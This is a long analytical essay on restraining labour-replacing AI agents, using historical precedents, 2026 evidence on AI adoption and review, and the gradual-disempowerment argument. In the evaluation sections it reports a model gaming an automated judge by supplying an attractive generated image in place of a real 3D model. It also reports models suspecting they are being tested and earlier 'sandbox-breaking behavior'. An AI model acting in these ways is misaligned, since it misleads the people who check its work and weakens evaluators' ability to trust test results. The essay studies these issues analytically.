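Nuclear power has close substitutes, yet countries have restrained it less consistently than nuclear weapons. Italy banned nuclear plants, while France built many. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by a research group interested in the future of AI, estimates that safety regulation has raised the cost of building a plant in the United States tenfold. It also estimates that each year such restrictions cost some countries tens of billions of dollars and cause thousands of deaths.

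The restriction also made the substitutes look better. Up to about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of new capacity by a steady fraction. Then regulation and protest reduced the number of plants, so builders learned less and costs stopped falling. In Arthur's model, the leading technology improves because buyers choose it, and governments kept nuclear power from improving in this way by refusing it. A test of whether a substitute is nearly as cheap will therefore partly measure the effect of earlier restraint.

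### How American controls on encryption failed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. For much of the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. In practice they could sell ordinary software abroad if its keys had no more than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to crack a 40-bit message in three and a half hours. At the same speed, 128-bit encryption, which Americans could buy at home, would have taken many times the age of the universe to crack.

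The Clipper Chip was the US government's plan for domestic encryption. The National Security Agency designed it for telephones, and the Clinton administration announced it in April 1993. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with a warrant could get both halves and listen in. The chip sent a block of data with each call to identify which key they needed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected this block. A user could therefore try made-up blocks until the chip accepted one, which would take about 65,000 tries on average, and then make calls the police could not decrypt. Few customers outside government wanted the phones, since they could buy rival products that gave the police no access.

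The export limits had a different weakness, because encryption software was hard to keep inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters also printed PGP's code in books, which the rules did not restrict, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages back into computers. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the limits on retail products.

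Barnett and colleagues are right about the outcome but exaggerate the coercion. They describe the backdoors as mandatory, whereas the administration tried to spread the Clipper Chip through its own purchases and easier export licences. They also say the efforts collapsed within five years, which is true of the chip but not of the export rules, which dated from the Cold War. Those rules gave the government some years of weak encryption abroad, but they also left lasting security flaws. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites back to the old export-grade keys.

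The failure to hold back encryption fits the substitutes rule, since banks and dissidents had no adequate alternative to it. But the ease of copying software explains the failure at least as well. The US government controlled plutonium far more successfully during the same period, but a programmer in Helsinki could write encryption software without any material that the government could withhold.

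### Cloning and edited babies

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996 after 277 attempts, showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal. Britain and many other countries soon made it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned human embryo. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, and the US Congress debated a ban several times without passing one.

There are probably no human clones partly because cloning is slow, since a country that copied its best engineers would wait more than twenty years for the first clones to start work. In animals, which are a rough comparison, people used cloning where there were customers and no ban, despite many failed pregnancies. Breeders clone cattle and polo ponies, and some pet owners pay tens of thousands of dollars for a copy of a dog. In humans, the same failures would horrify almost everyone, and couples who want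 a child usually have other ways to have one.

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way the child can pass on, is a better test. Parents would benefit as soon as the child was born, so slowness alone can't explain why so few have tried it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Chinese rules had banned implanting edited embryos since 2003 but set no criminal penalty, so a court convicted him in December 2019 of practising medicine illegally, after finding that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. He was sentenced to three years in prison and fined three million yuan, about $430,000. China later made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

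The law evidently didn't stop him, and professional norms worked only in part. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously once the news was out, but a few abroad had known of his plans and told nobody who could intervene. Weak demand was probably a large part of the reason nearly everyone else held back. The fathers in his trial had HIV, and clinics could already protect a child from infection by washing the sperm. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. With so little demand, moderate laws and a strong taboo were enough. They would have to restrain many more people if editing could reliably make a child cleverer.

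### What two collections of cases found

Three technologies are too few to test a rule, and two projects have looked for more. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then study the promising ones using a common set of questions. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering. Nuclear weapons and human genetic engineering are on a longer list of cases still to study.

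Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint more broadly, as any decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use, for whatever reason. Maas has compiled about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more work. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Another is the mechanised sawmill, which English investors neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it.

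Both projects searched for cases of restraint, so neither can show how often restraint succeeds. Maas also points to a bias in the other direction, because historians overlook technologies that nobody built, which leave few traces. Motives are a harder problem. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a later version of his essay, he finds that governments often dropped a project because it looked unworkable, cost too much or lost a bureaucratic fight. Worries about risk, treaties or public opinion seemed to decide the matter in only a few cases. Projects dropped because they looked unworkable are weak evidence about whether people could give up a technology that works.

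Geoengineering is the most interesting case for the substitutes rule because no other method cools the planet as fast. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming within months or years, for $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The benefits by mid-century might be a thousand times the cost, and large countries could each expect at least tens of billions of dollars. Yet no large country does it, because scientists and environmental groups have opposed even the experiments that might show whether it is safe. The report concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable regulation backs those norms, and that scientists have unusual influence early on.

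Such a norm can also weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is whether any particular actor was tempted to go ahead. The benefits of a cooler planet go to everyone, so an actor that held back may have given up $10 billion rather than $1 trillion.

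### Five features compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Strong encryption | Cloning and heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and speed of the advantage | Huge and immediate for a threatened state, small for many others | Large and immediate for anyone with secrets or payments to protect | Slow for cloning, small so far for editing |
| Substitutes | An ally's protection | None that kept eavesdroppers out | Fertility treatment and embryo screening |
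| Visibility of the inputs | Fairly high, because of the special plants | Almost none | Low, since a fertility laboratory is enough |
| Number of actors | A few dozen capable states | Anyone who could program | Many clinics, few with the skill |
| Ease of copying | Low, as each bomb needs its own material | Near total | Moderate, as each attempt needs skilled hands |
| Result | Nine states have them | Most controls ended by 2000 | Three edited children from He's trial, no confirmed human clone |

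A technology can be held back for long if few people badly want it, or if the people who do want it need something that others can withhold. Human cloning meets the first condition and nuclear weapons meet the second, at least for most states, while encryption met neither. This rule fits the three cases better than one based on substitutes alone. It is a guess from very few cases, but governments could use it to decide what to look for.

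### Where agents that replace workers would fall

Maas observes that past restraint was easier when a project was long, its payoff was uncertain, it produced nothing profitable in the meantime and one institution controlled the work. AI development mostly lacks these features. Agents could soon give employers a large advantage, and developers earn money from each improvement.

AI agents look easier to restrain than nuclear weapons in one respect, because they have a substitute wherever a worker with good tools costs about the same. Some of the inputs are also visible, since training the most capable models takes large clusters of chips, which outsiders can locate. Chips are therefore the most likely target for controls. But AI Impacts points out that a nuclear reactor can be recognised early in its construction, while a data centre that trains a new AI model may look much like one that updates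 a search engine.

The number of actors depends on whether one counts AI developers or the employers who might use agents. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) counts tens of firms and countries in AI development, which is similar to the number of states that could build a bomb, but millions of employers might use agents. A published model spreads as easily as PGP did, but PGP ran on a home computer, while a firm that wants to replace a thousand clerks has to run its copied model all day on chips it owns or rents.

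Pessimists give most weight to copying. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. It argues that chips don't meet this condition because smugglers already move them, China may learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. If free models are good enough for most business tasks, controlling the best ones will have little effect. This seems particularly relevant to office work, since tasks like chasing overdue payments don't require the most capable model.

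Nuclear rules were weak at first, and it took three decades and several shocks to make them strong. Robichaud concludes that weak early rules for AI are no reason to despair. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* also treats limits on spread, combined with norms about use, as the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful technologies with military implications. Violations may also matter less for rules that protect jobs than for rules that control weapons. One hidden bomb can destroy a city, but if a few hundred firms secretly used agents while a million others complied, most people would still have their jobs. But the firms that cheated would have lower costs, so inspectors would need to catch them before honest firms lost too many customers.

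Neither side says much about a further limit of the nuclear weapons precedent, which is that agents, unlike the weapons, are valuable only when used. Nuclear controls restrict who may have the weapons, and a strong taboo has kept those who have them from using them in war since 1945. Limiting agents to nine companies would still leave those companies free to rent them to every employer. Nuclear power may be a closer precedent for the replacement of workers, because governments restricted an ordinary product that people would otherwise have used every day. Italy could do without reactors partly because it could buy electricity from France. A country that kept agents out of its own offices could likewise buy cheap goods and services from countries that used them, but its own firms would then have to compete with those imports.

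## How much human work agents have replaced by late 2026

Agents can take control of the economy away from people only where employers use them in place of people. Studies of this replacement measure three easily confused things: how many firms and workers use AI, how much they produce with it, and how many people have jobs. By late 2026, use had grown enormously in software and moderately elsewhere. Output had grown much less than use, and employment figures showed a clear gap only among young workers in the jobs whose tasks AI does best.

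### How much code AI writes

Programmers took up agents earlier than most other workers, and their employers often announce how much code AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote over 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies measured these shares themselves and sell AI coding tools.

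Independent estimates are lower, though they count different things. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions (small blocks of a program). They ran it on more than 30 million changes by 170,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traces of AI in 17 percent of the latest proposed changes to open-source AI projects, which is a minimum because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace.

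Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI is easy to misread as the share of human work replaced. If a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day and her agent adds 400, AI writes 80 percent of the code but has replaced none of her work. If she drops to 20 lines and the agent writes the other 80, the share is the same, but the agent has replaced most of her coding. In both cases, someone still has to decide what to build and answer for it when it fails.

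Agents came closer to replacing a team when they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the Rust language with a single engineer supervising them. But a port is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and most jobs don't come with a finished version to compare against.

### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed evidence from inside a firm comes from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its technology chief told the developers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April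 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the paper treats its results as an upper bound for the industry.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To account for this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that raised everyone's output equally, such as a reorganisation. After this correction, their main estimate of the increase is a factor of 1.46. About a quarter of the gain came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

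The true figure could well be lower. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at roughly 14 to 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The gain was also larger in newer code, at 44 percent in projects begun since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, though the 12 percent could be due to chance. Most large companies run on old code, so this difference probably matters a good deal for how fast agents spread.

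These numbers measure output in pull requests, which are a rough unit. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They did work a little more, with activity outside office hours rising from 7 to 11 percent. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose to more than ten times its earlier level.

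By the end, the company labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written. Agents had taken over most of the code writing there, but the number of people directing that work had not fallen. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and pull requests per active developer by a factor of 2.09, which implies that about 50 percent more people were submitting changes. Some of them may have been managers who had rarely written code before, since managers gained the most from the tools.

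Agents did displace people from another part of the work, checking. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers also became less thorough. The share of pull requests they commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and they handled most of the extra load by approving pull requests without comment.

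He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes did not cluster after AI-written changes. Those measures would miss slower damage, such as a working program that nobody at the company understands any more.

### Why more code has not meant as much more software

A pull request has to pass through several more stages before it becomes part of a product people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI tools affected each stage, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched every developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when few people could have been using that tool without the study detecting it. The figures below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: software that completes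 a line of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish.

| What the study counted | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

The developers wrote seventeen times as much code and released 30 percent more software. Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used new software in four marketplaces for apps and other programs, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new apps had increased since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which.

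Their explanation is that each stage combines what the previous stage delivers with human effort. People have to review the code and decide when a version is ready. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is close to zero.

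A simplified version of one stage, in which code (C) and human effort (H) count equally, shows how strong the effect is. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where the power −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25.

| Code | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.89 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Ten times the code raises it by 26 percent, and adding more code beyond that would make no noticeable difference. Adding 50 percent more human effort raises output far more, because the stage is short of human effort.

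A firm can therefore get past the bottleneck by hiring more reviewers or by having machines do the review. The customer-support company mostly used machines. If other firms do the same, the gap between code and products could close fairly quickly, even if the machines review badly. Demirer and colleagues mostly observed public code, so firms may already have closed some of the gap in their unpublished internal software.

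### Firms and jobs outside software

The Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses is the broadest measure of AI use in the United States. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) says the share of firms that reported using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, in response to the same question. This is weak evidence of how much work agents have replaced, because the survey counts a firm where one person asks a chatbot to polish emails the same as a firm whose agents run the accounts.

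In *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Companies can define "scaling" for themselves, and some have reason to appear up to date. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This fits the pattern in software, where much of the gain was lost before it reached customers.

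Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University measure jobs directly, using payroll records from the American company ADP. In their August 2026 update to a study known as "Canaries", employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. According to the update's title, there has been no widespread displacement, so the gap applies to one age group. The gap fits the idea that AI does the simple tasks employers used to give beginners. It could also arise without anybody losing a job, if firms hire fewer graduates.

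The gap could also have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. When such firms cut back, they tend to stop hiring juniors first, and they have many of the jobs most exposed to AI. Comparing jobs within the same firm rules out causes that affect the whole firm equally, but not those that affect one occupation, such as a glut of computer science graduates or a move of junior programming abroad. The gap would be harder to explain without AI if it kept widening long after interest rates had settled.

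Figures from late 2026 don't settle how much human work agents have replaced. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that the Netherlands had 62,000 fewer self-employed people than a year earlier, out of about 1.2 million, mainly because the authorities had become stricter about sham self-employment. Among young people in creative and language occupations, the number fell from 13,000 to 11,000. That drop was steeper, at about 15 percent compared with 5 percent overall, and AI does this kind of work comparatively well, but the Dutch statistics office does not say whether AI played any part.

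In November 2026 OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork published a study of demand for freelance work. According to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, demand is shifting, and projects that involve AI have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit if freelancers feel optimistic about AI. Other freelancers could also be losing work altogether while AI projects grow, so the finding is better evidence about the freelancers who gained than about the total amount of freelance work.

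### Agents on paid freelance projects

Employment statistics can only show replacement after it has happened, while the Remote Labor Index tests whether agents could do the work at all. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers on Upwork to do, including product drawings, animations, data analysis and web apps. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. They vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the evaluators agree 94.4 percent of the time.

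When the index began in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In nearly half of the failures the work looked amateurish, and in more than a third it was incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Welingelichte Kringen reports that on 10 November the newer Fable 5.2 led with 41.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8 percent.

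The test originally gave agents $30 of computing per project. By July they had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, with up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise up to July therefore comes from this extra support rather than from better models. That wouldn't matter to an employer who wants the work done, but it makes the trend a poor guide to how fast the models themselves are improving. The Center for AI Safety says that the score doubles every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work. As the Dutch report points out, that is a forecast, and a score of 41% can double only once without passing 100%.

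The sample is also easier to automate than remote work in general. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out anything that involves talking to the client, physical labour or results that take months to judge. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval. They struggled with projects with many files that must be consistent with one another, such as building plans, and they often failed at programming. Yet AI wrote 90 percent of the code changes at the customer-support company. The most likely reason for the difference is that a developer there could explain the task, reject a bad attempt and ask again, while an agent in the index has only the brief.

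Agents do worse on some other tests of ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a research institute, reports trying six models on tasks that the institute's own staff do. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its general index of AI capability. One institute's tasks are a narrow sample, but unlike the freelance projects, they require knowing how a particular employer likes things done. Agents may therefore be unable to take over a whole job even if they can take over two-fifths of freelance projects.

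### METR's time horizon

Forecasts of substitution often rely on a different measure, the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks a model completes. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of four hours therefore has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours, which doesn't mean that it can work unattended for that long.

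A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for an employee. If the odds of success fall by 45 percent each time a task doubles in length, which is roughly how such curves tend to look, a model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 48 minutes. It would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of little more than a minute, if the curve still holds that far out. Jobs where a mistake is expensive need something near 99 percent reliability unless a person checks the work.

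The 50 percent horizon has grown quickly. METR (2026) published a table with its revised test that put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 then lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Opus 4.6 is the latest that is fairly reliable.

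The measure reached its limit because METR has few tasks that are too long for the newest models to complete. Its revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to only 31. Within weeks, METR (2026) reported that even the larger set was nearly exhausted. Longer tasks are expensive to make because skilled people must spend days on each one, and METR needs a way to score the result that a model can't cheat. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that some models go unmeasured because METR has limited capacity.

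Time horizons have a more basic problem outside software. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate them from the freelance projects and could not, because agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A 12-hour horizon in software therefore gives no basis for predicting when an agent could do an architect's 12-hour task.

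### Two accounts of what slows substitution

Agents can do much more than employers have them do, and writers disagree about whether this gap keeps people in control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it does. They compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. After a better AI model appears, somebody must likewise build products with it, and organisations must then change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these changes to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous or where the law requires a person.

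Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in the meantime, more and more jobs will consist of directing and checking AI systems. They expect firms to want this because uncontrolled systems make too many costly mistakes to be worth using. On this view, slow adoption gives governments years to notice and correct problems.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, agree that checking holds back the use of AI, but they doubt that firms will keep doing it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI as broadly capable as a person.) In their model, the cost of having an agent do a task keeps falling as compute gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because checking takes human time and experience. Early products such as chatbots and image generators did well because people can judge their output quickly. As agents take on longer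 tasks, more work falls into what the paper calls the runaway risk zone, where work costs almost nothing to do but too much to check.

Competition then rewards firms that don't check, when someone else bears part of the damage. Suppose reviewing a change to a program costs $40, and 2 percent of changes contain a fault that review would catch and that would otherwise do $3,000 of harm. Skipping review causes an expected loss of $60 per change, so society is better off if firms pay for the review. But if customers bear two-thirds of the harm, the firm's expected loss is only $20, and skipping review makes its costs $20 per change lower than those of a careful rival. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that make firms pay for the whole loss, and public spending to make checking cheaper.

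The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate of how much a client can afford to spend checking an agent's work. Its 240 projects cost clients $143,991, or about $600 each. Suppose a client gives 100 such projects to an agent at $150 each, then hires freelancers at $600 each for the 59 that the agent doesn't do acceptably. The client would spend $50,400 instead of the $60,000 that freelancers alone would cost, so using the agent saves money only if checking costs less than $96 per project.

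- Agents and freelancers together cost $15,000 plus $35,400, which is $50,400, against $60,000 for freelancers alone. The client saves $96 per project.
- To find out which 59 fell short, somebody has to inspect all 100. If an inspection costs more than $96, the client would do better never to use the agent.
- A client who accepts everything uninspected pays only $15,000, and 59 of the 100 deliverables are not good enough.

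This calculation is a rough estimate because it assumes that every attempt uses up the July limit for Fable 5 and that expensive projects fail as often as cheap ones. At July's success rate, the client would have lost money by using the agent even if inspections had been free. Agents have since improved enough to make careful use worthwhile in some cases, but careless use is still much cheaper, and Catalini and colleagues worry about the temptation this creates.

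An AI checker can approve work that people would reject. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and tuned it on older models' work until its average matched the human verdicts. It then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, where people had accepted 6.25 percent, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people had accepted 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude, untextured 3D model of a bathroom and supplied an attractive picture of the room from an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have seen the problem, but today's agents are still poor at operating such software. Catalini and colleagues predict this kind of failure, in which the checker shares the weaknesses of the system it checks.

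Tests before release may also become less informative. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

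The evidence on the pace of adoption mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. The share of firms using AI rose by four percentage points in eight months, profits hardly changed, and programmers who produced vastly more code released only 30 percent more software. Even the customer-support company, with unlimited tools and an order from its leadership, took ten months to double its pull requests, and the old parts of its code barely benefited. Narayanan and Kapoor would find it harder to explain why the best score on paid freelance work rose from 2.5 to 41 percent in thirteen months. They have always distinguished such progress in capability from adoption, but it does mean that firms lose more by adopting late.

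The evidence on checking favours Catalini and colleagues. When reviewers at the customer-support company ran out of time, the company kept merging most changes with less human attention rather than holding them until somebody had read them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without an explicit review. Outsiders who worked this way got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members.

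*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that people reviewed about 80 percent of ordinary changes in its sample of AI projects, and that the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people probably account for it. Among those the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent at the start of 2024 to below 30 percent. These people often made changes without review even before agents were common, and agents seem to have let them make many more.

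This evidence does not show that unchecked work has done much harm so far. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a software company can undo a bad change within minutes, so reviewing fewer changes may be sensible, and that a hospital or a bank would behave differently. The share of changes undone at the customer-support company stayed stable, which supports their argument, but it would also have stayed stable if there were faults that nobody had found yet. The study also does not show that competitors forced the company to review less, since the company's own target rewarded only merged changes.

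The gap in jobs for young workers could matter more in the long run than its size suggests. Catalini and colleagues point out that people learn to judge work by first doing its simple parts, which agents take over. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately but runs short of experienced reviewers perhaps ten years later, when its agents produce far more work that needs reviewing. If AI is behind even part of the gap, some employers have already begun to reduce the supply of people they would need to return to working without agents.

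## How people who are no longer needed for work could lose their influence

By late 2026 employers still needed most of their staff. If agents one day did most of the work, people would lose wages, but they could also lose their say over governments and companies, which listen to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave this process its name and its fullest account. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at a leading machine learning conference in July 2025. Their argument makes six claims:

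1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If machines do the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
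5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse.
6. People could end up unable to direct resources or events, and in the extreme case unable to support themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People have influence because hospitals need nurses and treasuries need taxpayers. They notice elections but hardly notice this influence, because no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and colleagues claim that today's institutions would serve people worse if they could function without people's work and taxes, though not that these institutions are fair now. This could happen even if AI improves gradually.

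### The economy

About 60 percent of national income in the United States goes to workers. This gives them influence, because employers have to offer terms they will accept and companies have to make things they will buy. If agents do the work, the income goes to the agents' owners, and companies have more reason to make what the owners want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute loss. In a relative loss, people control a smaller share of the economy but may still live better than before. In an absolute loss, they can no longer afford what they need, for example because companies running agents outbid them for land and electricity.

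*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) models a competitive economy in which the labour share of income that produces the highest wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. For example, in a textbook production function with 20 units of capital per worker and a labour share of s, output per worker is 20^(1−s), and wages are s times that.

| Labour's share of income | Output per worker | Pay per worker |
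|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 33% | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 17.2 | 0.9 |

As labour's share, the part of output that wages can buy, falls from 60 to 20 percent, output more than triples, so pay still rises by about 10 percent. By the time the share reaches 5 percent, pay has fallen by more than half. The exact numbers depend on the units for capital, so only the pattern matters.

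*Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examined. If so, some further automation should raise pay there, and a falling labour share is poor evidence that workers are getting poorer. The share is a better guide to workers' relative influence, which can shrink even while their pay rises.

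People may also lose influence before agents replace them. A student who expects agents to do the accounts by the time she qualifies has little reason to study accounting, and an employer who expects the same has little reason to train her. The resulting shortage of accountants gives employers another reason to buy agents. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests another way people could lose influence early. Workers will probably face competition from people who work with AI assistants before they face competition from agents alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their output reflects human values less well, work could drift away from what people want even while people still hold the jobs. An economy in which AI only assists people would therefore not be completely safe from this problem.

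### Culture

Until recently, people wrote nearly every story, song, sermon and news report, and other people decided whether to pass it on. Ideas needed living people to spread them, which loosely limited how harmful a successful idea could be. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, won thousands of converts in the nineteenth century but have almost died out.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken if AI systems create, select and increasingly consume the ideas that circulate. Ideas could then spread without benefiting people, or even being tolerable to them. AI could also produce material that exploits human weaknesses, and do so far faster than people learn to resist it. People might come to rely on AI for companionship and advice.

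This is the most speculative part of the theory. Recommendation algorithms already select much of what people read, but researchers still argue about their effects, so there is little basis for predicting much stronger ones. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the internet forum LessWrong, one critic accepts that AI will produce more closely tailored content but doubts that it would fool everybody about the state of the world. For the theory to hold, though, it would be enough for people to disagree about what was happening until it was too late to act together.

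### The state

Kulveit and colleagues write that citizens provide a state's tax revenue, staff its army and police, and run its legal system.

Tax is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a country has an income of 100, and its government taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. Suppose also that labour's share of income falls from 60 to 20 percent.

| | Before | After |
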